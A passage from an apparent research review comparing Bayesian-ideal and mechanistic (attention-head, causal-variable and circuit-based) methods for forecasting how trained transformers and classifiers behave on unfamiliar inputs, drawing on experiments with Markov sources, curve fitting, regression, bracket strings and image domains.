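where both averages are over the prior. The formula uses the probability of the whole sequence, so observations in every row affect the prediction. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on fresh sequences from each family and then ran four tests with the weights fixed. Neither predictor received any signal that a test had begun. In two of the tests, the sequences could not have come from the training family's rules.

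| Test | Inside the training family? | Quantity, in bits | Forecast | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | No | Regret after very many tokens (forecast) and after 1,024 (transformer) | 2.237 | 2.309 |
| Change of source | No | Extra regret when both chains change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Unseen context | Yes | Saving over a uniform guess after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Copying | Yes | Gain from token order after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

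The permuted-label test resembles the fair coin, because the ideal can never reach the right answer. Feder and Urbanke shuffled the table that assigns labels to pairs and kept the new table fixed throughout the sequence. The source is as predictable as before, but the values that a predictor decodes with the old table no longer vary independently. Suppose the first value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the second is always 0, so that the pairs (0,0) and (1,0) are equally common. If the labels of (1,0) and (1,1) are then swapped, the sequence decoded with the old table appears to consist of (0,0) and (1,1). A predictor that treats the two values as independent gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of a quarter. Its loss is two bits per token, although one bit would be enough, and no amount of data removes the extra bit.

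For any permuted source, the regret that remains is

$$R_\infty=\big[H(A_{t+1}\mid A_t)+H(B_{t+1}\mid B_t)\big]-H(A_{t+1},B_{t+1}\mid A_t,B_t)$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the current values according to the old table, $A_{t+1}$ and $B_{t+1}$ are the next ones, and $H$ is the entropy left in the quantities before the bar once those after it are known. The bracket is the lowest loss available to a predictor that treats the values separately. The last term is the loss of a predictor that knows the source. The calculation requires the test source's probabilities but no measurement of the network.

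At depth four, the formula gives a limiting regret of 2.237 bits for infinitely long sequences, averaged over the test sources. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal's regret was still 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309, so the network was closer to the ideal than it appears in the table. At depth one, the limit was 0.966 bits, the ideal's regret was 1.039 and the network's was 1.040.

High regret alone would be weak evidence here, because a learner with no information about pairs would also do badly. The 1,024 tokens provide only about 16 observations for each of the 64 rows. Feder and Urbanke therefore also compared the predictions themselves. At the end of the sequences, the KL divergence between the ideal's probabilities and the two-layer network's was below 0.005 bits, so the network was giving nearly the same wrong probabilities as the ideal. The match was poorer early on,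 and after 32 tokens the network's regret exceeded the ideal's by 0.209 bits at depth four and 0.320 at depth one. For four-layer networks with the same amount of training, these gaps were about 0.06 and 0.09 bits.

The other test outside the family is the midway change of source already mentioned, with the switch after 256 tokens. The ideal's regret is a sum over the two chains. If an unchanged chain contributes $r_u$ and a changed one $r_c$, the totals for zero, one and two changes are $2r_u$, $r_u+r_c$ and $2r_c$, so two changes should add exactly twice as much regret as one. Doubling the network's own extra regret from one change gives a forecast of 0.345 bits for two changes, and the measured value was 0.350. This doubling is only weak evidence of Bayesian weighting. The absolute level of regret is a more specific forecast, and it was also accurate. After two changes, regret was 0.417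 bits for the ideal and 0.416 for the network. Without a change, it was 0.062 for the ideal and 0.066 for the network. Both the ideal and the network were still adapting 768 tokens after the switch.

The remaining two tests stay inside the training family but isolate particular abilities. One measures predictions made just after a token's first appearance, when the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base family, the ideal can still infer the base distribution from the other rows. At depth one, its loss was 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform guess, and the eight-layer transformer's was 0.793 bits lower. At depth eight, the transformer's loss exceeded the ideal's by 0.012 bits, compared with 0.211 for a baseline that simply counts tokens. In a control family whose rows share no base, the ideal prediction is uniform. The network trained on that family did almost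 exactly the same, while counting tokens made predictions worse.

Feder and Urbanke used the copying test to find out when it helps to look up what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. They trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on the same sequences, but shuffled the tokens after the first for one network in each pair. That network could learn how common each token was, but not which tokens tend to follow which. The difference between the two networks' losses on ordered sequences measures the value of order. They measured this value for the Bayesian ideal by comparing its loss with that of a Bayesian predictor that ignores order.

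At depth three, the networks' gains matched the ideal's forecast almost perfectly. At depth zero, order contains no information, and the ideal forecasts a small loss from looking for it. The networks also had a loss, but after 32 tokens it was 0.067 and 0.061 bits in two training runs, about twice the forecast of 0.031 bits.

The researchers could not adjust any parameter in these forecasts to fit the network, which makes the forecasts much more convincing than ones based on a prior chosen afterwards. However, the researchers chose which tests to run and report, the sources are synthetic, and the largest network had 26 million weights.

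### A cruder ideal for a small network

The same experiments include a clear shortfall from the Bayesian ideal on sequences from the training distribution. In the hidden-encoding family, each sequence uses a new table that assigns 16 labels to pairs of values, and the predictor must work out which labels belong together. The Bayesian ideal averages over all 259,459,200 distinguishable tables, weighting each by how well it explains the sequence so far. A cruder ideal ignores the pairs and treats the 16 labels as the states of a single ordinary Markov chain.

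After 1,024 tokens, the full ideal had a regret of 0.038 bits and the cruder one 0.124. Two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, so the cruder ideal would have forecast them better. Training them on four times as many sequences reduced their regrets only to 0.128 and 0.120. Eight-layer transformers trained on the larger number of sequences reached 0.040 in both runs. The training distribution and the loss were the same throughout, so an analyst would have needed to know something about capacity to choose the right ideal.

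Even the number of layers isn't always enough to predict how closely a transformer will match the full ideal. Two four-layer transformers with the same design and amount of training, but different random seeds, ended at 0.107 and 0.056 bits. One was close to the cruder ideal, and the other was much closer to the full one.

The loss can't show that the small networks ignored the pairs and computed the cruder posterior, because many different predictors have a regret near 0.13 bits, including one that uses the pair structure badly. Similarly, a match with the full ideal doesn't show that a network computes the full posterior.

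### Curves that the training functions don't contain

Müller and colleagues tested the Bayesian ideal on curve prediction. Their transformers received up to 100 points from an unknown curve, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the heights, and predicted the height at a new position. The training curves came from large but finite lists, so the researchers could compute the ideal prediction exactly by averaging the predictions of every curve on the list, weighted by posterior probability.

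In one experiment, every training curve was a step function, which is flat, jumps once and is flat again. When the researchers gave the network points from a gentle slope, it predicted a smooth rise like the average of many training curves, though no single training curve has that shape. For example, suppose a curve's height is 0 at position 0.4 and 1 at position 0.6, and the jump is equally likely to be anywhere between. A quarter of the possible jumps come before 0.45, so the average height is 0.25 there and 0.5 at position 0.5.

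Averaging can also flatten a curve. A network trained on sine waves of one frequency received points from a wave of a different frequency. Waves of the training frequency fit these points about equally badly at many different offsets. Their peaks and troughs cancel in the average, so the Bayesian ideal predicted a nearly flat line, and the network did too.

A third network was trained on a mixture of straight lines and level sine waves. Given points from a wave with a slight upward slope, it predicted a sloped wave, again matching the ideal, which combines lines and waves. Longer training improved the match, though with diminishing returns. As the slope increased, the eight networks with the lowest training loss all predicted waves that were too tall. Müller and colleagues attribute this error to the architecture, and the ideal alone does not predict it.

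The ideal also forecasts some failures to generalize. When the list includes steps both up and down, an equal mixture of two curves can reproduce a bump (a rise followed by a fall). But each curve fits part of the bump very badly, so neither gets much posterior weight. The ideal therefore predicts something much flatter than the bump, and adding data doesn't help. The network did the same as long as the prompt was reasonably probable under the training distribution.

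When the researchers made the bump taller, and so less probable, the network stopped following the ideal. Its predictions began to resemble those of a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new position the height of the closest example. This departure from the ideal is consistent with the weak pressure that the training loss puts on rare inputs, but one could not predict from the loss alone what the network would do instead.

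The forecast of growing error failed in another case. As the prompt includes more points from a sloped wave, the ideal's prediction gets worse, as it does for the fair coin. But the network kept predicting a sloped wave. It had trained on prompts of up to 100 points, so the prompt's length wasn't unfamiliar. The network did better than its ideal, so a forecast based on the ideal would have been too pessimistic.

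Some of the failures involve common prompts. The transformer that couldn't count identical coin tosses had a prior covering biases from 0.01 to 0.99. The ideal probability of another head rises from 0.66 after one head to 0.91 after ten in a row, but the network's prediction stays the same. About 9% of ten-toss prompts from this prior are all heads, so they are common in training. Feder and Urbanke's transformers, which receive information about each token's position, did not have this problem with coins. Both architectures are trained to approximate the same kind of posterior, but only the one with position information can represent it.

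Müller and colleagues present most of these results as plotted examples rather than as errors averaged over many prompts. The results are good evidence that the Bayesian ideal can predict surprising shapes, but they don't show how often its predictions are right.

### The dispute over combined functions

The results on sloped waves appear to contradict an earlier finding. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights on a mixture of linear functions and sinusoids. It predicted either kind well. On weighted sums of the two, it did reasonably well when one component dominated, but when both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic in ways that the examples in the prompt did not justify.

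Yadlowsky and colleagues found a similar decline with sinusoids alone. Most training frequencies were near 1, and less than one in ten million were below 0.01 or above 5, which is roughly 100 examples in about a billion training sequences. The model still predicted well at moderately rare frequencies but failed at extreme ones. They concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training mixture covers than on any general ability to extrapolate.

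Müller and colleagues reply that a posterior over familiar functions can produce new ones, so training data alone can lead to this kind of generalization. They present the sloped wave as a result researchers had thought impossible. But the two experiments differ in several ways, most importantly in noise. Yadlowsky and colleagues mainly used exact function values. After a few examples, practically no line or sinusoid passes through every point of a weighted sum, so the prompt has zero density under the training distribution and the ideal is undefined. Adding noise gives every set of function values positive density, so the ideal exists.

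The amount of noise also affects how quickly the posterior settles on one curve. Müller's sine waves had a height of 0.2, only twice the standard deviation of the noise. Each example makes a line that captures none of the wave less probable, relative to the true curve, by a factor of about $e$. If the noise were a tenth as large, the factor would be about $e^{100}$. The posterior would then usually settle on one curve after a few points, and the ideal would no longer predict a sloped wave.

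Noise can't fully explain why the two groups' results differ, since Yadlowsky and colleagues mention similar results when they added it to the targets. Their sinusoids also varied in frequency and height, and their models failed on sums that weighted the components roughly equally, whereas Müller's model succeeded on a wave of known frequency with a slight slope added. Both groups found that models behaved well close to the training functions and worse further away.

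The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Yadlowsky and colleagues asked whether the predictions were good, while Müller and colleagues asked whether they matched the ideal. An erratic prediction could in principle match the ideal if the ideal itself predicts badly. Testing this would require computing the posterior for Yadlowsky's mixture with noise and comparing it with the network's outputs on the same sums.

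### When the inputs change and the tasks don't

Most of the forecasts so far concern unfamiliar tasks, such as a new coin, a new set of transition probabilities or a new curve. In regression we can leave the task alone and change only the inputs, and the ideal then makes an unusually clear forecast. If $w$ is the unknown weight vector, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w\mid \text{examples})\propto p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

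The distribution of the inputs doesn't depend on $w$, so it cancels, and the ideal uses the same rule whether the inputs are small or large. Normally distributed training inputs also give every input positive density, so the ideal is defined for all of them. An analyst should therefore expect a network that approximates the ideal to handle rescaled inputs well.

A single attention layer can fail this test completely. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analysed a simplified layer without the usual softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights summing to one. They proved that, from a suitable starting point, training reaches the lowest loss this layer can achieve. Given $M$ examples, the trained layer in effect estimates the weight vector as

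$$\hat w\approx\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac{x_1y_1+\cdots+x_My_M}{M}$$

and multiplies this estimate by the new input. Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The weights store this matrix, so the layer doesn't recompute it for each prompt.

With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, the layer multiplies each input by its target and uses the average product as the slope. If the true slope is 0.5, the average product is 0.5 times the average of $x^2$, which is 0.5 on familiar inputs. If all the inputs are three times as large, the average of $x^2$ becomes 9 and the estimated slope becomes 4.5. At the input 3, the layer then predicts 13.5, but the true value is 1.5. Ordinary least squares divides by the observed average of $x^2$, so it still estimates the slope correctly. In general, scaling the inputs by $c$ makes the layer's prediction $c^2$ times the true value, and longer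 prompts don't correct the error.

With enough examples, the same layer still predicts well under other shifts: unusual weight vectors, noisy targets, and a query from a different distribution than the examples. Zhang and colleagues could derive all of this from the formula, so the best function this layer can compute forecasts both the successes and the failure, while the unrestricted Bayesian ideal forecasts only the successes.

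Larger transformers are less fragile, but they also fail on some unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression tasks, with inputs of variance 1 in every direction. The networks still worked when the variances differed between directions but averaged 1. They failed when the average variance was 4 or 9. At 9, an input's squared length averages 180, compared with 20 in training, so training practically never produces such inputs. The prediction error also rose sharply when a prompt had more examples than the training prompts, whereas the Bayesian ideal forecasts less error with more examples. Zhang and colleagues suspect the error rose because the network's codes for the later positions were still at their random initial values.

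*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) makes the most direct comparison with the ideal, using tasks drawn from a mixture of weight vectors. It tests a transformer on scaled inputs, scaled weight vectors and shifted weight vectors. The transformer behaved similarly to the Bayes-optimal predictor when the weight vectors changed, but was more sensitive than that predictor to scaled inputs. The ideal was therefore a useful guide to errors caused by unfamiliar tasks, but it predicted too little error on unfamiliar inputs.

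*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for this asymmetry. It splits a network's error into the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal and the network's distance from the ideal. When the input distribution shifts, only the second part incurs a penalty, which is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. This is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The analysis applies to a transformer with uniform attention, and it explains where the additional error comes from but not which wrong answer a network will give.

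Longer prompts reduce the error from some shifts. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) studies a transformer whose weights the researchers set to imitate ridge regression, the ideal for normally distributed tasks. As the prompt grows, the model depends less on the training distribution of tasks and the training noise level, because the examples outweigh the prior. But if the weights contain a fixed assumption about the inputs, as in the layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed, more examples from the new distribution do not remove the error.

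Softmax attention has a related weakness. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a softmax attention layer on prompts whose inputs come from a small set of mutually perpendicular vectors. To answer a query, the layer only has to find earlier examples with the same vector and return their target. But it learns to compare vectors only along directions seen in training. If the test vectors are perpendicular to all of those directions, every comparison scores zero and attention spreads evenly. With ten vectors, the correct one gets a tenth of the attention, and the prediction is no better than a random guess.

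Deng and colleagues show that the error depends on the overlap between all the training and test vectors, not only on whether they span the same space. Some rotations within the training space also make the layer no better than guessing on particular queries. The new vectors have zero probability in training, so strictly the training distribution defines no ideal for them. Extending the linear rule to them seems the natural choice, and an analyst who did so would forecast perfect answers because the correct target is in the prompt.

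*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on exact least-squares problems and tested it on targets outside the training distribution. Scaling the inputs tenfold raised its mean squared error by a factor of $10^8$. The solution found by gradient descent from zero scales with the targets, so making them ten times larger would raise its squared error only a hundredfold. The ideal solution is exact at any scale, because each problem has 20 noise-free equations for five unknowns.

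Training on varied inputs can help, but how much depends on the architecture. When Zhang and colleagues drew new input variances for every training prompt, their simplified layer still failed because it can store only one correction for all prompts. In their example, its average prediction was a third of the true value. The GPT-2 networks improved with varied training but still performed worse than least squares at the largest scale. Zhang and Cao (2026) used a different method for classification in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. They trained one layer to imitate a step of gradient descent, applied it repeatedly, and proved a bound on its error out of distribution.

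## Do circuit-level descriptions forecast better?

An analyst who had examined the weights of Zhang and colleagues' single attention layer could have forecast its failure on rescaled inputs. The case for mechanistic descriptions is stronger still when several rules minimize the training loss equally well. The objective doesn't determine which one the network will follow outside the training support, so an analyst who knows only the data and the loss has to guess. But the trained network's weights determine its output for every input. If its internal activity on familiar inputs depends on which rule it has learned, an analyst could identify the rule before the network receives unfamiliar inputs.

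### Two rules that agree on every training string

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, meaning that closing brackets never outnumbered opening ones when read from left to right. Every invalid training string had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify all the training strings correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

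The rules disagree about a string such as `())(()`. Its running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The counting rule accepts the string because the count ends at zero, but the nesting rule rejects it because the count drops below zero at the third bracket. The researchers kept all such strings out of the training data and tested the networks on 1,000 of them.

All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they differed widely on the test strings. Sixty-six accepted every test string, as the counting rule does. Of these, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Another 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the test strings, although only three rejected them all. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but made nesting more common in networks with two. Among networks with the same settings,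 a different random seed could change the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

An analyst could add a preference for simple rules to the objective and forecast counting, because the nesting rule requires the same final comparison plus a check at every earlier position. This forecast would be wrong for nearly all the two-layer networks, only 2% of which leaned towards counting. It would also be wrong for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. All the LSTMs the researchers trained on this task rejected more than 60% of the test strings. Any forecast that uses only the data and the objective must also be the same for two networks that differ only in their random seed, so at best it could give the proportion of networks that will follow each rule.

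### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the rule in the networks' attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each distribute their own attention over the string. They examined how each head distributes its attention from the marker after the last bracket, where the network gives its answer. A violation is a position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In the example above, the third bracket is the only violation, so a head separates violations from the rest of the string if it gives that bracket more attention than any other position, or less than any other. They called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position this way on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

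They predicted that a network with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings, as predicted. The absence of a hierarchical head was less informative, because 32% of the networks that rejected most test strings lacked one.

To compare this forecast with simpler ones, the researchers fitted several predictors on 150 networks, tested them on the other 120, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In a harder test, they held out all the networks with one combination of depth and weight decay.

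| Basis for the forecast | Random splits | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random splits, the training settings alone gave the best forecast. They did not in the last column, but they could hardly have done better than chance there. All 30 networks in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so this baseline can rank them only by width, which had no significant effect on behaviour. The harder test does establish that attention differs between nearly identical networks in a way that helps to forecast their behaviour, and neither the settings nor the objective can supply that information.

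None of the general statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, refers to nesting, yet they did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. Most of the predictive power therefore doesn't seem to depend on understanding what a head tracks. But that understanding suggests a forecast for a single network, whereas the statistics are useful only after someone has trained a predictor on many networks whose behaviour is already known. Testing on held-out networks protects against overfitting the predictors, but not against choosing the definition of a hierarchical head, including its 80% cutoff, after seeing how the networks behave.

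The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary was also the main clause's auxiliary, as in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", so a rule that moves the first auxiliary and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary gave the same correct question. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary produces the incorrect question "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

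In this task, the predictor was a head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of these mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models did so. Forecasting this behaviour for every model would therefore have been right for 67% of them, compared with about 72% for a forecast based on the head. The head did better on AUROC, at 0.76, but the evidence from this task is clearly weaker than the evidence from the bracket task.

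### A rule left over from early training

Eighteen of the bracket networks followed neither rule. On the test strings, they accepted those that began with an opening bracket and rejected the other 55%. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with those settings. On familiar strings, checking only the first bracket would be right just 75% of the time, because it accepts every valid string and half the invalid ones, so the networks must do something else on those strings.

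Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training, and that later training suppressed this circuit on familiar strings but did not remove it. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase, which fits this explanation. The absence of the heuristic from networks with weight decay also fits, because weight decay tends to eliminate weights that no longer reduce the loss. But the researchers did not isolate the circuit, so this remains a hypothesis.

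This is a problem for normative explanations. An analyst who lists the rules that do well in training would leave out one that gets a quarter of the training strings wrong, but the 18 networks follow that rule on unfamiliar strings. The attention patterns would not have revealed it either. One-layer networks have no hierarchical heads, so an analyst could correctly predict that they won't check nesting, but not whether they will count or look at the first symbol.

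### A predictive pattern that works against its rule

Researchers who offer a mechanistic explanation usually claim that a component helps to produce the behaviour, not merely that the two occur together. Li and colleagues tested this claim by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the effect. They made every attention head spread its weight evenly over the string. A transformer can in principle check nesting with uniform attention, so the test does not rule out the nesting rule from the start.

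The hierarchical heads were of two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend more to non-violations. Both types predicted the nesting rule about equally well, but ablating them had opposite effects. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the test strings, as one would expect if those heads help to check nesting. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so the attention in those heads had been working against the rule it predicted.

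The opposite effects appeared when the researchers classified heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. When they used the familiar strings, which are all a forecaster has, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A likely reason is that some heads change roles. All the test strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head should favour positions that are not violations. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while suppressing it, but it is weaker evidence that the forecast relied on such patterns.

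In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers accept this and treat attention as a sign of the rule rather than its cause. They compare their approach to genetics studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance without first establishing the mechanism. This is legitimate for forecasting, since a reliable sign is useful whatever produces it. But a correlation across one population of networks may not hold in another, and without a causal account it is hard to know when to stop trusting it.

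Causal tests can also mislead when they are run only on familiar inputs. Ablating attention in the bracket networks reduced accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the test strings. The two effects were weakly correlated across networks (0.24). An analyst who ran this standard test on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter.

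### When a description stops applying

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and describes several that failed when the data changed. In one case, researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They identified a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not generalize to ordinary web text in the same model.

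The same paper gives an invented example of how such failures can arise. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people might represent the profession or the gender, and no training example can distinguish the two. A description of the neuron based on familiar inputs is therefore ambiguous between them, just as the objective was ambiguous between the two bracket rules.

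We can find out how the neuron responds to a female doctor by running the network, but that would be measuring the response rather than forecasting it. Li and colleagues cite one case where a description of a model's internals led to a correct forecast. Gurnee and colleagues inspected a language model's attention patterns in a counting task, proposed a specific way it should fail, and constructed a kind of visual illusion for the model that confirmed their account.

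Internal activity can also show that an input is unfamiliar. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a language model with 25 million weights on simple stories without typing errors. When they put an error in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in one of the model's layers. Such an increase is a reason to be careful with existing descriptions of the model, but it doesn't predict what the model will write.

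### Forecasting whether a language model is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) estimated whether a model's answer to a particular input was correct, a narrower goal than finding the model's rule. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, and started from mechanisms that other researchers had proposed.

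In one task, the model must decide whether a price falls within a given range. The proposed mechanism computes two intermediate variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. To locate a variable, the researchers search for directions in the model's internal activity that carry the variable's value. They swap the activity along these directions between two familiar inputs and check that the answer changes as the mechanism implies.

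Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same kind of swap on an unfamiliar input. Suppose the model has answered no to a new question because the price is too high. The researchers copy the value of the "below the upper bound" variable into the model's processing of familiar questions that it answers correctly. If the model has computed the variable properly, the copied value should change the answer to a familiar question from yes to no. They repeat this with many familiar questions and forecast that the original answer was correct if the copied value consistently has the expected effect. Another method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to detect the variable's value and forecasts an error when the classifier has low confidence.

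The other four tasks were finding the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The researchers tested two changes to each task's prompts. They compared their methods with the model's own confidence and with linear classifiers trained to detect errors from internal activity, whether or not that activity played a role in the mechanism. Half the answers in each test set were correct. The scores below are again AUROCs.

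| Change to the prompt | Best existing method | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Different currency symbol (prices) | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names (unrepeated name) | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Different language (city's country) | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Distracting extra option (exam questions) | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Longer passage (Harry Potter) | 0.931 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and on average it improved on earlier methods by 13.84%. Its advantage was largest for the prices and names, where researchers understand the mechanism well, and smaller or absent where they know only part of it. The mechanism proposed for the exam questions, for example, covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer.

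Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence measures also grew with the distribution shift. In the city task, the prompt included two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and the best confidence measure scored 0.933, compared with 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The same confidence measure dropped to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931. This is good evidence that the causal variables contain information about errors that the model's confidence does not.

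However, Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task's mechanism, not the training distribution. The training data may well have included many typing errors and pound signs, so some of these inputs may not be out of distribution in the usual sense. The researchers also chose changes that reduced accuracy. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new input and taking its answer into account, so it can flag that answer as doubtful before anyone checks it, but it can't forecast the answer.

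The researchers conclude that causal features are the most robust basis for such forecasts, whereas the heads in the bracket networks could be informative without supporting the rule. The two results are compatible because the first comes from comparing different inputs to a single model and the second from comparing many networks. Causal importance is also not sufficient for a good forecast. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

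### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

Choosing a model may only require ranking the candidates. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) forecasts which of several image classifiers will be most accurate on a new kind of picture. Its main dataset, PACS, contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object. Each classifier trains on three of these kinds of picture, and the paper forecasts its accuracy on the fourth.

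The researchers extract a separate circuit for each class in each domain. They add small trainable modules to the later layers of a pretrained network, set one unit at a time to zero, and measure how much the output for the correct class changes. The most influential units become the circuit's nodes, and the effects of these units on later ones become its connections. A graph-comparison function then gives any two circuits a similarity between 0 and 1. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another, the Circuit Alignment Score for $c$ classes is

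$$\text{CAS}=\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, dogs and horses. If the dog circuits for photos and sketches have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.7, the average within classes is 0.75. If the similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.2, the average between classes is 0.25. The score is the difference, 0.5. A network that used one circuit for everything would score zero.

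The theory compares a classifier's circuits on the training data with its circuits on new domains, but in the experiments the researchers calculate the score without images from the new domain, by averaging it over pairs of training domains. If the dog circuit stays much the same across photos, paintings and sketches, they forecast that the classifier will also handle cartoons. This is reasonable if cartoons change the circuits about as much as the known changes of style do, but the calculation provides no way to check this. The researchers describe the score as a predictor based on weights alone, although extracting the circuits also requires labelled training images.

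The alignment score was tested on 48 classifiers, which combined four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularization. Its rank correlation with accuracy on the new domain averaged 0.88 across four choices of that domain. Three standard measures of similarity between internal activations had correlations of 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. Accuracy on held-back images from the training domains was a stronger competitor, with a correlation of 0.73, and is much easier to obtain than the alignment score. On vision transformers, another circuit-based method had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the alignment score, but that method uses unlabelled images from the new domain. On two larger datasets, the alignment score had correlations of 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for held-back accuracy.

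Part of this advantage may come from choices that a forecaster would have had to make in advance. Banerjee and colleagues tried three functions for comparing graphs, which gave correlations of about 0.89, 0.82 and 0.75 on PACS, and used the best one for their main results. They kept 30, 60 or 164 units in each layer depending on the dataset, in each case the number with the highest correlation among those they tried. With the weakest comparison function, the score would hardly have outperformed held-back accuracy on PACS.

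The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only the architecture and training settings, the kind of information that gave the best forecasts on random splits of the bracket networks. Such a baseline might do well, because classifiers with the same training objective tended to have similar alignment scores and accuracy. But the alignment score also ranked architectures well when the objective was the same, so it must contain some information beyond the objective.

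The researchers prove that the estimated ranking approaches the ranking by the true average score as the number of sampled domains grows. The probability of putting two classifiers in the wrong order falls at least as fast as one over the number of domains, but PACS leaves only three domains to sample. To connect scores to accuracy, the researchers assume without proof that a classifier with higher average accuracy always has a higher average score. They prove only that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every domain must have circuits that stay similar across domains and distinct between classes. For real classifiers, they rely on the observed correlations and accept that the relationship is approximate. The guarantee therefore gives no independent reason to expect the ranking to work on a new collection of classifiers.

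In the same experiments, circuits extracted from different samples of the same PACS domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.096, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different domains. Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the change between domains. A careful description of the circuit a network uses for photos may be a poor description of what the same network does with sketches.

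### What each method forecasts

The normative forecasts in earlier experiments were usually much more detailed than these mechanistic ones. For example, Feder and Urbanke's ideal specifies which wrong predictions a network will make.

| Method | What the analyst uses | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian ideal | The source of the training data and the new input | A probability for every outcome |
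| Attention heads (Li and colleagues) | Attention on familiar inputs and a list of possible rules | Which rule a network will follow |
| Counterfactual simulation (Huang and colleagues) | A known mechanism, plus the model's activity and answer on the new input | Whether the answer is correct |
| Circuit Alignment Score (Banerjee and colleagues) | Circuits from several training domains | Which classifiers will be most accurate |

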